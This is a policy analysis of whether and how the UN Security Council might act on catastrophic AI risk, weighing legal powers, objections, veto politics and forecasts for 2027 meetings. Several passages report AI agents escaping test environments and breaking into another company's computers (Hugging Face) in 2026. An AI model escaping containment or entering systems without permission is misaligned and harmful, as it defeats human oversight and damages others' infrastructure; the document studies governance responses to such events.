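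Members have been reluctant to accept this reasoning. While negotiating the October 2024 presidential statement, they dropped a commitment to anticipate the effects of scientific advances and kept only one to take them into account. They also removed language encouraging the Secretary-General to cover these advances in his reports on particular situations.

The Council could probably already make a lawful finding on loss of control over AI, though a narrow one would be easier to defend. For example, members could find that AI agents entering states' critical computer systems without permission may threaten the peace, because one state could mistake the intrusion for an attack by another. This finding would not require any assumption about superintelligence, and it would connect AI to the Council's oldest concern, war between states.

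### A danger that no country can contain alone

Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that AI escaping human control is a danger "none can contain alone", as The News International reported. An agent that gets out of a laboratory in one country can run on rented computers in another, so even a government that regulates its own developers perfectly is exposed to mistakes made elsewhere. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds that differences between national rules may let people misuse high-risk technologies across borders, since they can work from wherever the rules are loosest.

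This is a strong argument for cooperation but not necessarily for using the Council. Climate change also crosses borders, and governments deal with it mainly through a separate convention. Frontier AI may not need a worldwide agreement at first, because so few countries build it. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called on a smaller group of countries, those that host AI development or belong to its supply chain, to agree on what AI must never be allowed to do (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

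Bengio's point supports a Council rule on emergency cooperation better than one on how companies build AI. Preventing an AI system from escaping depends mostly on the few countries where developers train frontier systems, and an agreement between the United States and China would do more than a Council resolution that neither carried out. After an escape, though, any country with a data centre might have to help find the system, preserve the evidence and shut it down. A duty on every state would be useful then, because a single refusal could leave copies running.

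### Speed, and rules that are hard to repeal

In December 2024, Guterres urged the Council to act decisively on international guardrails for AI and said that every moment of delay "increases the risk for us all" (UN Geneva, 2024). His examples were largely military, but his point about delay applies at least as well to frontier AI. A treaty can take years to negotiate and binds only the states that join, whereas the Council can bind all 193 UN members with one vote. Article 103 of the Charter gives the duties the Council imposes priority over other treaties, so a government could not cite a trade agreement to justify ignoring them.

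No other international body can impose binding obligations on all states. The Council used this power 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. But it took 100 days to agree on a ceasefire resolution during COVID-19, while the United States and China were arguing. The Council acts fast only when its permanent members already agree, and they do not agree on AI. Even when the Council votes quickly, states may be slow to comply, as many have been with Resolution 1540.

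Acting quickly has another drawback, because a permanent member can veto the repeal of a resolution, which lawyers call the reverse veto. If the Council hurriedly adopted a rule based on how much computing power a developer uses, and researchers then found ways to build dangerous systems with much less, the rule could stay in force for as long as one permanent member wanted to keep it. An expiry date would solve this problem by requiring members to agree to renew the rule, but the rule might then lapse just when states needed it.

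The argument from speed is therefore strongest in an emergency. If an AI system were spreading and governments agreed that they had to stop it, the Council could take just days to order every state to cooperate, while a treaty would take too long to negotiate. The Council has a smaller advantage over a treaty in setting rules for how companies should develop AI over the next decade.

### Two AI powers with vetoes

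Blinken told the Council in 2024 that its members had to help set and eventually enforce norms on AI. The Council is attractive partly because the United States and China, where developers build most frontier AI, both have permanent seats. Many international forums lack one or the other, or include them only as two members among nearly 200. An agreement that both accept would cover most frontier developers.

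Their presence is useful for discussion because other governments can hear the two countries' positions and answer them in the same room, with an official record. But the two may not reach agreement there, since they can meet without the other 13 members and often prefer to. Their talks on reporting AI incidents to each other, which the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal, took place outside the Council.

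The most common objection is based on the same fact. The countries whose companies are most likely to cause a catastrophe could block any action against themselves, so Pakistan's 2004 complaint about five nuclear powers overseeing everyone else's disarmament applies equally to AI.

This objection is correct about enforcement, and the Charter contains only a weak, partial remedy. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. If an American AI agent damaged another country's hospitals and this led to a dispute between the two governments, the United States would in principle have to abstain from a vote on recommendations for settling it. Members have seldom applied this rule in recent decades, and it does not cover sanctions or other measures under Chapter VII.

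The objection is weaker for rules that the permanent members are willing to accept. Resolution 1540 binds the United States and China as much as anyone else, even though nobody could punish them for breaking it. The United States and China could also refuse to sign a treaty, but the other states could go ahead without them, whereas a veto blocks a Council resolution for everyone. Supporters of AI rules who expect a veto should therefore not make the Council their only route. The objection doesn't apply to meetings, which nobody can veto.

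### Governments the Council leaves out

In its account of the September 2025 debate, the Stimson Center found it ironic that a body whose permanent membership reflects the world of 1945 was discussing technology that moves faster than diplomacy. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. In that debate, Guyana and Somalia warned of digital colonialism, and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for other countries' technology. For these governments, the rules on AI will also determine who gets to use it, and they have little reason to leave that to a body where they have no permanent seat.

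The General Assembly has a good record of winning support for resolutions on AI. In 2024 it adopted two by consensus. That December it adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later it passed a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, which shows that it can also take up grave dangers.

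Russia has told the Council that AI belongs in more inclusive forums, but its voting record weakens its case. In the General Assembly, the UN's most inclusive forum, only Russia and North Korea voted against the military AI resolution. Russia may have had specific objections to that text, but the vote shows that it doesn't support everything the Assembly does. Brazil and Ghana raised the same concern about the Council, so the concern doesn't depend on Russia's credibility.

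The Assembly cannot bind states, and Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) judges its nuclear resolution to be limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025) notes that the Assembly's first session on AI governance left out the military side, and the newer UN bodies, the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, both have civilian mandates. A dangerous system that escaped from a military laboratory could fall outside their remit.

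Governments can use more than one forum. South Korea sponsored the Assembly's resolution on military AI and then convened the Council's 2025 debate. Security Council Report suggests small arms as a model. The Council first took them up as a separate subject in 1999, and in 2001 a conference called by the Assembly agreed a programme to curb the illegal trade. The Council did not adopt a general resolution on small arms until 2013, but it used arms embargoes and peacekeeping mandates to deal with the weapons in particular conflicts. All UN members could thus shape the general rules while the Council dealt with individual wars.

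AI fits this model only partly, because the Council has no embargo or peacekeeping mission through which to supervise frontier developers. Dividing the work between the Council and the General Assembly still makes sense. The argument that all states should be represented is strong when the Council writes lasting rules. Switzerland supported more Council work on science, but said of cyber operations that making rules was the Assembly's job. The argument is much weaker against an open debate, which UN members outside the Council can join.

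### Whether talk of security makes things worse

Brazil warned at the Council's first AI meeting, in 2023, against treating AI too much as a security matter. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation, meaning that officials present something as a grave danger to justify urgent measures that people would not normally accept. A government that hears AI described as a matter of national survival may conclude that it must build the most powerful system before its rivals do. It may also keep its safety research secret, even from developers in other countries who could use it to prevent accidents.

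There is some evidence for this concern. In 2023 the UN's advisory board on disarmament warned that the military use of new technologies risked "arms-race-like dynamics". The United States used its Council presidency in March 2026 to hold a briefing on energy, critical minerals and security. According to Security Council Report, the United States argued in its concept note that these minerals would become even more important as AI and robotics spread, and asked how to secure supplies while advancing national security priorities. Governments therefore already discuss AI in the Council as something to compete over.

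However, the Council did not start the race. Companies compete for customers and governments for military and economic advantage, and Trump cited the contest with China when he rejected controls in 2026. One more meeting probably adds little to pressures this large. Its effect also depends on which danger speakers describe. If they warn of a rival getting ahead, the natural response is to speed up, but if they warn of a system that nobody controls, building it first offers no protection because the winner would lose control too.

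The other worry is that a few countries will use the language of security to justify controlling AI. A licensing system for frontier AI could work like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a handful of countries keeping the technology and promising to share the benefits. Their companies would gain a protected market, and their governments could call any challenger a danger to the world. This is a more serious objection to duties imposed by the Council, because the permanent members would draft them and have done something similar before.

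But power over AI is already concentrated without any such rules. Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that "a handful of men" hold almost unlimited power over the technology, The Next Web reported. Keeping AI out of the Security Council would leave them with that power. Whether the rules apply equally to today's leading companies matters more. A ban on new entrants would protect those companies, while requiring every developer to report escapes and submit to outside tests would limit them most. The objection therefore justifies examining the wording of a draft, but not opposing every draft.

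### A disputed and vaguely defined risk

LeCun told the Council in 2024 that there was no evidence that existing AI posed an existential risk, and Kratsios spoke dismissively of the idea in 2025. A legal version of their view is that states should not take on burdensome legal duties because of a danger whose probability nobody can estimate. If the Council could act on any catastrophe that some experts think possible, it could act on almost anything.

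Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) give the fullest legal reply in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They accept that scientists do not agree on the probability of human extinction from AI, and that most experts who warn of it do not claim it is likely. They then apply the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that when an activity could do serious and irreversible harm, governments should not delay preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life in human rights law, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

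They also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century comparable to a nuclear war. The survey predates the current generation of systems and measures opinion, not the risk itself, but it shows that the worry was already more than a fringe view.

The argument from precaution has two weak points. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content and status, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, so a government that rejects it is not obviously breaking the law. The duty they describe also falls on states, and each state could meet it through national laws or a treaty, so it gives the Council a reason to encourage regulation without making the Council the regulator.

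Uncertainty alone doesn't settle the matter, though, because governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear accidents without knowing the odds. LeCun's claim was also about the systems of 2024, and AI agents have since escaped from test environments. Those escapes make it harder to dismiss loss of control as pure speculation, but they don't prove that extinction is likely.

Precaution addresses uncertainty about the risk but does not solve the separate problem of vagueness. The Stimson Center noted that speakers in 2025 raised such a wide range of AI concerns that the Council would need to narrow its focus if it took the subject further. A resolution that told states to prevent "catastrophic AI risk" would not make clear what they had to do. The Council could still impose a precise duty without defining the risk precisely, for example by requiring states to report, within a fixed number of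 days, any AI agent that left its test environment and entered another organisation's computers.

### Companies and unclear responsibility

The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council was built to respond to identifiable actors, conduct attributable to them, and threats its members can recognise. AI fits this poorly because private companies build most of it, outsiders can rarely see how it works, and victims may not know who is responsible. The Center's argument concerns conflicts involving AI, but loss of control makes the same problem harder. According to Security Council Report, UN advisers have raised the possibility of systems that nobody could meaningfully attribute to any person, company or state.

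The law on state responsibility makes this worse. To hold a government responsible for a cyber operation, a victim has to connect the two, for instance by showing that the government controlled, funded or at least knowingly tolerated the operation. The United States government did not order OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Sanctions against the United States for that incident would have had no legal basis and would have been politically impossible.

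But the Council has several ways around this difficulty. It dealt with Ebola even though there was no one to blame. It has long imposed sanctions on individuals and companies as well as governments. In Resolution 1540 it told states to regulate private conduct on their own territory, which does not require proof that any government did wrong. In the Tadić case, the ICTY judges noted that Chapter VII measures coerce the culprit but also oblige every other member to cooperate. The Council can therefore require cooperation even when there is no culprit.

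The line between companies and governments is also less clear than the objection assumes, because some AI companies now supply armed forces, which the Council already deals with. The Geneva Graduate Institute points out that leading AI companies have dropped their earlier bans on military uses of their technology. The US defence department has signed contracts with several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and both Ukrainian and Israeli military operations have used Google's technology.

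Unclear responsibility is a serious objection to the Council punishing someone after an accident, but a much weaker objection to imposing duties that states carry out beforehand. It may even be a reason to impose some of those duties, since requiring developers to keep records of what their AI agents do would make it easier to establish who was responsible.

### Whether national rules are enough

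In September 2026 Kratsios told the Council that worries about controlling AI did not justify new structures of global governance, and Russia wanted states to decide on controls nationally. There is a good case for this view. The few governments with frontier developers on their territory can inspect, fine or close those companies, and the UN cannot. National rules are also easier to correct, and countries can learn from each other's mistakes. Nabil adds in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single UN agency for AI would struggle, because AI raises different problems in different fields and UN members have competing priorities and values.

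The appeal to national control has limited legal force. Article 2 of the Charter forbids the UN to intervene in essentially domestic matters, which would normally include how a country regulates its companies. But the same article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. If the Council found that loss of control over AI threatened the peace, a government could not rely on Article 2 to resist such measures.

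In early 2025, Druzin and colleagues surveyed national and international rules on AI and found little that addressed the gravest risks. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from advanced models. The European Union's AI Act required that some systems have a way to be shut down, but neither it nor the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, directly addressed human extinction. In September 2025, California passed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

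Even if one country's AI rules were good, other countries would still depend on them. Australia, for example, has little say over how OpenAI builds and tests its agents in America. A country in that position needs at least a right to be told promptly about a breach, and the law in the developer's country may not give it that right.

Kratsios's argument would still be persuasive if the United States and China both adopted strict rules, told other governments about accidents and let outsiders check compliance, because duties imposed by the Council would then add little. If they do not adopt such rules, the argument fails, but the Council cannot supply the missing rules either, because either country can veto them.

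## How likely further high-level meetings and decisions are

Another Council meeting on AI is much more likely than a decision, because the United States and China can each veto a text but not a meeting. The estimates below cover the 12 months from 5 December 2026. They are judgements based on how often the Council has held such meetings and made such decisions before, adjusted for what has changed since.

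| Event by 5 December 2027 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Another formal high-level meeting mainly about AI | 80 per cent |
| Another high-level meeting mainly about catastrophic AI risk | 35 per cent |
| A presidential statement mainly about catastrophic AI risk | 3 per cent |
| A resolution mainly about catastrophic AI risk | 1 per cent |

The word "mainly" excludes a debate on drones in which one speaker mentions runaway AI, or a terrorism text with a sentence on chatbots. A looser definition would raise all four figures, so they are not directly comparable with a forecast or prediction market that uses one.

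### How often the Council has met on AI

The Council held four formal meetings on AI between 18 July 2023 and 5 December 2026. All four were high-level. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies* records this for the first two, and its *What's In Blue* for the third. Four meetings in about 3.4 years is a rate of about 1.2 a year.

If meetings happen at random but at this constant average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of a year with no meeting is e^−1.2, or about 30 per cent. The chance of at least one meeting in the next 12 months is therefore about 70 per cent.

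This count slightly overstates how often meetings happen, because it starts on the day of the first meeting and so is certain to include one. Excluding that meeting leaves three in 3.4 years, which lowers the rate to just under 0.9 a year and the chance of a meeting to between 58 and 59 per cent.

Four meetings are also very few to calculate a rate from. A standard 90 per cent confidence interval for the first calculation runs from about 0.4 to 2.7 meetings a year, which puts the chance of a meeting between 33 and 93 per cent.

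The assumption that meetings happen at random is also wrong, and another meeting is more likely than it implies. Governments plan these meetings as signature events, and the gaps between them were fairly regular, at 17, 9 and 12 months. Every completed 12-month period that began after 19 December 2023 included a high-level AI meeting. The last two meetings took place in the week when world leaders come to New York, which gives a Council president an obvious date.

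The result also depends on what counts as an AI meeting. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate on conflict resolution and technological change on 24 November 2026, according to a notice from his office (Valsts prezidenta kanceleja, *TIEŠRAIDE*, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres spoke there almost entirely about AI. Including that debate brings the Council's total to five meetings and raises the chance of another within a year to 77 per cent. But there would then be some case for including Greece's high-level debate on emerging technologies and maritime security, held on 29 October, and several older debates on cyber operations, so it is simpler to leave them all out.

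### Why one meeting on catastrophic risk gives no firm rate

The same method is much less useful for meetings on catastrophic risk, because there has been only one. One meeting in 3.4 years is about 0.3 a year, which would make the chance of another within 12 months 26 per cent, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from under 2 per cent to about 75 per cent.

The result also depends heavily on the starting date. If the count begins with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, on the theory that the incidents created a new situation, one meeting in five months implies a 91 per cent chance of another within a year. If the count begins just after the September meeting, there have been none since and the estimated rate is zero. Looking at which governments will be able to call such a meeting, and whether they would want to, is more informative.

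### Who will hold the presidency in 2027

Liberia is president in December 2026. The five new members join on 1 January, as the French Foreign Ministry's *Newly elected members of the UN Security Council for the 2027-2028 term* (2026) confirms. If the presidency continues in English alphabetical order, the presidents in 2027 will be:

- January to March: Portugal, Russia, Trinidad and Tobago
- April to June: the United Kingdom, the United States, Zimbabwe
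- July to September: Austria, Bahrain, China
- October to December: Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, France

Britain's Council presidency in April is probably the best opportunity for a second meeting on catastrophic risk. Britain called the first AI meeting in 2023, and in September 2026 its foreign secretary told the Council that the AI executives' warnings were right. But Britain also wants to use its G20 presidency to develop common safety standards, and it may not want to irritate the United States in the Council while seeking its agreement in the G20. The chance that Britain holds such a meeting in April is perhaps 20 per cent.

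China will preside over the Council in September, when world leaders next gather for the General Assembly. UN Peacekeeping (2026) describes a Council president as "wearing two hats", as a neutral facilitator and a national representative. China has called the Council's role in AI governance indispensable, so it could well choose AI for its main event, though it would probably prefer a broad theme that includes development and access to technology. The heads of American AI companies might also be less willing to answer questions if China chaired the meeting than if France did. A Chinese meeting on AI is quite likely, but the chance of one mainly about catastrophic risk is about 10 per cent.

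The other presidents are each less likely to hold a high-level meeting on catastrophic risk. Russia thinks the Council is the wrong place for AI, and the United States rejects what such a meeting would probably be meant to encourage. In 2025 Portugal was interested in guides to AI in conflict and in help for UN missions facing disinformation. Austria has led General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, so that would be its natural AI subject. Together, the presidents other than Britain and China have perhaps a 10 per cent chance of holding such a meeting within the 12 months. If the three chances are independent, the chance that none leads to a meeting is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent, which leaves the 35 per cent in the table.

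France's next turn comes in December 2027, almost entirely after the 12 months end. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, described the September meeting as the first step in a longer effort, according to Puel, so France has some reason to hold a second. Extending the period to 31 December 2027 would raise the chance of a meeting on catastrophic risk to about 45 per cent.

Some of the elected members most interested in technology will not hold the Council presidency in 2027. Greece, which helped to organise the informal AI meeting of April 2025 and the October debate, leaves the Council at the end of 2026, as does Denmark. Latvia made new technologies one of the two priorities of its first presidency, alongside Ukraine (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council*). It stays for another year, but its next turn would come in February 2028,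 after its term ends. Kyrgyzstan, which promised in 2025 to promote peaceful uses of AI, has won a seat (Star-Telegram, 2026) but will not preside until January 2028.

These countries can still hold informal meetings at any time, but a high-level meeting usually needs a willing president, who can act quickly. France's plan became public only nine days before the September meeting, as Lecourrier.vn reported, so a calendar with no AI meeting on it would be weak evidence at this stage that none will take place.

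China's presidency in September, Britain's in April and the regularity of past meetings make another high-level meeting on AI in general more likely than the base rate. The departure of Greece and Denmark from the Council and the timing of France's presidency make one less likely. On balance, a probability of 80 per cent seems reasonable.

### A Secretary-General nobody has chosen yet

Guterres has pressed the Council on AI since its first meeting on the subject, and he leaves office on 31 December 2026. The Council must recommend his successor to the General Assembly, which requires nine votes and no veto, as a resolution does. By 4 December it had held ten secret straw polls on the candidates without agreeing on one, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

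Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade and development body, led the latest poll. Eleven members encouraged her candidacy and four discouraged it, but two of the four were permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had seven in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members.

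The choice of Secretary-General, or a vacancy in January, would change the chance of a Council meeting on AI by no more than a few percentage points, because member governments call the meetings and negotiate the texts. Any Secretary-General can brief the Council and could draw its attention to an AI emergency. Grossi would know more than the other candidates about inspecting a dangerous technology, but he has the least support of the four whose results ABC News gives. Nusseibeh was her country's UN ambassador when it co-hosted an informal Council meeting on AI and disinformation in 2023. If the post is vacant in January, a caretaker will probably avoid anything that divides the permanent members.

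The deadlock matters more for the chance of a decision. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said all 15 members wanted to settle the matter in 2026, but with less than a month left they had not done so. The Council also struggled in 2026 to appoint the chairs of its own committees. By July it had gone longer without them than at any time since it began recording these appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Although neither dispute was about AI, a Council that struggles this much to fill posts that everyone agrees should exist is unlikely to agree quickly on what to do about a new technology.

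### What the Council did about technology in autumn 2026

The Council discussed technology often that autumn, but most of the discussion had little to do with losing control of AI. The informal dialogue on 2 September was about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Members will probably find it easier to return to that subject, because they can discuss whether software can help a mediator or give early warning of a massacre without having to defend a position on global governance.

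The presidential statement on terrorism planned for 11 September is a better guide to what members might put in a text. Global Issues reported tense talks over its wording on technology, even though no member defends terrorists. A statement on loss of control would face the same difficulty, and a permanent member opposes its whole purpose.

At the debate on 24 November, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and a framework for managing those risks with independent oversight. This was close to what Bengio had requested in September, but according to Xinhua, Guterres wanted governments to do it through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, which are outside the Council. He gave the Council the narrower duty of ensuring that competition over new technologies does not destabilise peace. Catastrophic risk was again one concern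 among many, and the three risks to peace he singled out were military AI, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries.

Global Issues reported that an informal Council group of experts on technology and security held its first meeting on 18 November. Security Council Report (2026) had recommended such a group in March, along with voluntary commitments to keep members' attention on the subject. The group could partly make up for the Council's lack of structured access to technical expertise on AI, which the Center on International Cooperation identified in September. Ambassadors who hear from specialists regularly may be quicker to recognise an incident that matters.

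The group could make another meeting more likely by doing the preparatory work, or less likely by giving members a less public place to talk. It probably won't make a resolution much more likely. Council members set up a similar informal group on climate and security in 2020, and the Council still has no general resolution on climate change.

The Center also recommends recurring briefings on AI. If members agreed to hold one every year, the base-rate calculation would be unnecessary, because a meeting would already be scheduled. These briefings might be at ambassador level, though, so they might not count as high-level.

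### Why a decision is so much less likely

None of the four AI meetings produced a text, but four meetings are too few to estimate how often one will. Other general subjects provide more evidence. The Council adopted a resolution on AIDS six months after first debating it, and one on small arms after 14 years. It has adopted no general resolution on climate change after nearly 20 years of discussion, on cyber operations after ten, or on AI after more than three. Across the five subjects, that is two resolutions in about 47 years of discussion, or roughly 4 per cent a year.

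The closest comparisons for a presidential statement are climate change, which got one after four years, and cyber operations, which have had none in ten. Together with AI, they have had one statement in about 18 combined years of discussion, or between 5 and 6 per cent a year. The rates are only rough starting points, because the five subjects are not a random sample and exclude the Ebola and COVID-19 resolutions, which were left out because they dealt with emergencies.

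Both rates are too high for catastrophic AI risk in 2027, because the United States openly opposes international rules on AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government proposes a mild resolution, and that France and Britain each have a 95 per cent chance of letting it through, China 70 per cent, Russia 50 per cent and the United States 10 per cent. If the five decide independently, the chance that none of them vetoes it is about 3 per cent. With odds like these, most sponsors would not propose the draft, which further reduces the overall chance of a resolution.

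The permanent members' decisions aren't really independent. As long as the United States objects openly, China and Russia don't have to reveal whether they would accept a particular text. If the chance of American agreement rose to 90 per cent, the same calculation would give 28 per cent, but Russia might then become more obstructive than it seems now.

A presidential statement is slightly more likely because it can commit members to very little. All five permanent members say they want people to stay in control of AI in at least some uses, and a statement might only repeat that and welcome the Scientific Panel's work. But it needs the consent of every member, and the American government has shown little interest even in non-binding talks. According to Klare (2026), the United States was among the countries that did not attend the UN's first meeting on military AI, a three-day informal exchange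 in Geneva in June 2026.

Broad support elsewhere wouldn't remove these obstacles. Around 100 countries tried and failed to start negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva in November 2026. Loss of control is a newer subject and harder to define than autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed for over a decade and can picture fairly easily.

The Council is much more likely to mention AI in a text on another subject than to adopt a decision on catastrophic AI risk. Guterres's July 2026 review of peace operations made closing their technology gap a priority, so members may well add wording on AI to a text about peacekeeping.

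### What would raise the odds

A grave incident would raise the chance of further meetings and decisions the most. The break-ins of summer 2026 led to a meeting but no text, so a new incident would have to be far worse to produce one, for instance an AI agent that shut down hospitals in several countries and kept running. An emergency meeting would then be almost certain within days, and the chance of a resolution might rise to about 20 per cent. This possibility accounts for most of the 1 per cent in the table.

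The Council's response would depend heavily on which country's system caused the harm and which countries suffered. If an American system harmed other countries, the United States would expect blame and might block a resolution, much as it and China delayed the COVID-19 resolution for months. If the system also did serious damage in the United States, the American government might need other countries' help quickly, because copies could be running in data centres in dozens of countries. It could then sponsor the resolution itself, as it did with a resolution against terrorism in 2001.

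An understanding between the United States and China would remove the most obvious obstacle. The Center on International Cooperation says the two governments were working on a narrow deal on AI incidents in September. If they reached one, they could ask the Council to endorse it and encourage other states to report incidents too. The Council did something similar in July 2015, when it unanimously endorsed the Iran nuclear agreement six days after the negotiators finished. But all five permanent members had negotiated that agreement, whereas Russia would have no part in an American–Chinese deal and might object to endorsing it. The two governments might also prefer not to involve the Council, in which case their deal would make a Council text no more likely.

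A change in American policy would matter almost as much, but it is unlikely in the next 12 months. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so his administration would have to change its position. It might do so first on biological weapons. Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to help with verification. A resolution against the use of AI to make such weapons would fit that aim and count as a decision on catastrophic risk, though it would not address loss of control.

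At the historical rate of about 4 per cent a year, the chance of a general resolution within five years is nearly one in five. By then the United States, Russia and France will each have had a presidential election, and any of the three could have a different policy on AI.

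## What precedent the meetings set for later AI governance

The Council will probably meet on AI again but is unlikely to adopt a decision on catastrophic risk soon. Any effect the meetings have will mostly come through what governments, companies and other UN bodies do afterwards. The Council's record on other subjects shows what its discussions have led to before.

| Subject | First meeting or proposal | First agreed text | First Council duty on all states | Time taken | Who helped or blocked |
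|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | December 1945 | January 1946, in the General Assembly | None on governments' own bombs | One month to a text | The wartime allies proposed a commission together; the Soviet Union vetoed its plan in 1948 |
| Weapons of mass destruction in private hands | September 2003 | April 2004 | April 2004 | Seven months to both | All five permanent members agreed |
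| AIDS | January 2000 | July 2000 | None | Six months to a text | The United States pushed and doubtful members went along |
| Ebola | August 2014 | September 2014 | None | 20 days to a text | The affected states asked for help |
| COVID-19 | March 2020 | July 2020 | None, though the Council demanded a ceasefire | 100 days to a text | The United States and China delayed it |
| Climate change | April 2007 | July 2011 | None | Four years to a text | Germany negotiated a statement; Russia vetoed a resolution in 2021 |
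| Cyber operations | November 2016 | None | None | Ten years without a text | Members disagreed over international law |
| AI | July 2023 | None on AI itself | None | Three years without a text | The United States opposes global rules |

Only the resolution on weapons in private hands created duties for all states. Every permanent member wanted it, nobody in the Council defended the people it targeted, and treaties already covered much of the same ground. The Council adopted it seven months after President Bush's speech, without a long series of meetings. The Council has debated climate change for nearly 20 years without creating any duties, so the number of meetings on a subject is a poor guide to whether a binding decision will follow.

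The resolutions on disease had more modest success. Most of their requests, such as for trained peacekeepers or more doctors, were hard to oppose, and governments that ignored them faced no penalty.

Most of the conditions that made the 2004 resolution possible would also hold for a resolution against AI-made biological weapons. Loss of control over AI looks more like atomic energy in 1946, because the countries that lead in AI have vetoes and any limits would affect them first. It may also be hard to prove who is responsible, as with cyber operations.

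### What a meeting can leave behind

A Council meeting binds nobody, including the Council, so "precedent" is used more loosely here than in courts, where it can bind later judges. A meeting can make a subject a normal agenda item, give companies and scientists a role as briefers, supply wording that later drafters reuse, or move work towards or away from other forums.

The September 2026 meeting set its strongest precedent for the Council's agenda. A Council president who wants another meeting on loss of control can now point to one at which all five permanent members spoke. Governments sometimes try in advance to stop a meeting from becoming a precedent. The Group of 77 put on record that the 2007 climate debate set none, but Germany held another climate debate four years later. Kratsios's warning against a drift towards global governance had a similar purpose, and it probably won't prevent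 further meetings either.

Companies had briefed the Council before. Jack Clark spoke for Anthropic in 2023, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, spoke in 2024. In 2026 the speakers were chief executives, and their own companies' agents had caused some of the incidents under discussion. This could grow into an expectation that developers will explain serious incidents to governments in public. The expectation is still weak, because the executives came voluntarily and the Council did not require them to produce records.

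The meeting produced no agreed wording, which is a loss for anyone who wants a Council decision later. In 1992 the Council's leaders called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, and the drafters of Resolution 1540 could build on that 12 years later. The closest thing to shared language on AI comes from outside the Council. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The permanent members could perhaps all accept a sentence like that, but it would not cover a company's AI agent that leaves a test environment and breaks into another company's computers.

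There is little sign that the meeting moved work from one forum to another. Britain used it to promote its plans for the G20, but it was already due to hold the G20 presidency. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance after the September meetings as moving at three scales, and the Council is not among them: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's new universal processes.

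### Whether the Council draws work away from the General Assembly

Critics of a Council role fear it will split or displace the work that all UN members do together. This could happen unintentionally, because a small country may have only one or two diplomats in New York who follow technology, and ministers who have spoken in the Council may feel they have dealt with AI for the year.

Attention to AI in the General Assembly has grown, but agreement there has become harder. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that more delegations raised AI in the 2026 general debate than climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly adopted its first two AI resolutions by consensus in 2024. In late November 2026, its Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes all 193 UN members, approved a Russian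 draft on AI with only about two-fifths of members voting in favor. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release. Sputnik's Chinese-language service, part of Russia's state media, gives 42 abstentions.

The draft supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. According to Sputnik, it also calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and excludes military uses.

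Few governments would object to those aims, and most of the reported objections were about other things. EconoTimes reported that Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the text broke with a previous commitment and tried to shape separate UN talks on digital policy before they had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, described the result as a success against Western opposition.

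None of the objections that EconoTimes reports concerned the Security Council, so the vote is poor evidence that the Council's meetings damaged the Assembly's work. Consensus was also breaking down on other subjects. The committee took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved, including one on sand and dust storms. But that text passed by 179 votes to three, so AI was far more divisive.

The Council meetings may be indirectly connected to the Assembly vote on Russia's draft. Russia had told the Council for years that AI belongs in forums open to everyone, and its draft strengthened the case for such forums. The United Kingdom, which called the Council's first AI meeting, said the vote showed that the Russian text lacked consensus. Both governments probably considered who would lead the work as well as what the text contained. If they treat the choice of forum as a contest, each new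 Council meeting could give Russia another reason to seek a vote in the Assembly, and Western states another reason to vote against whatever Russia proposes.

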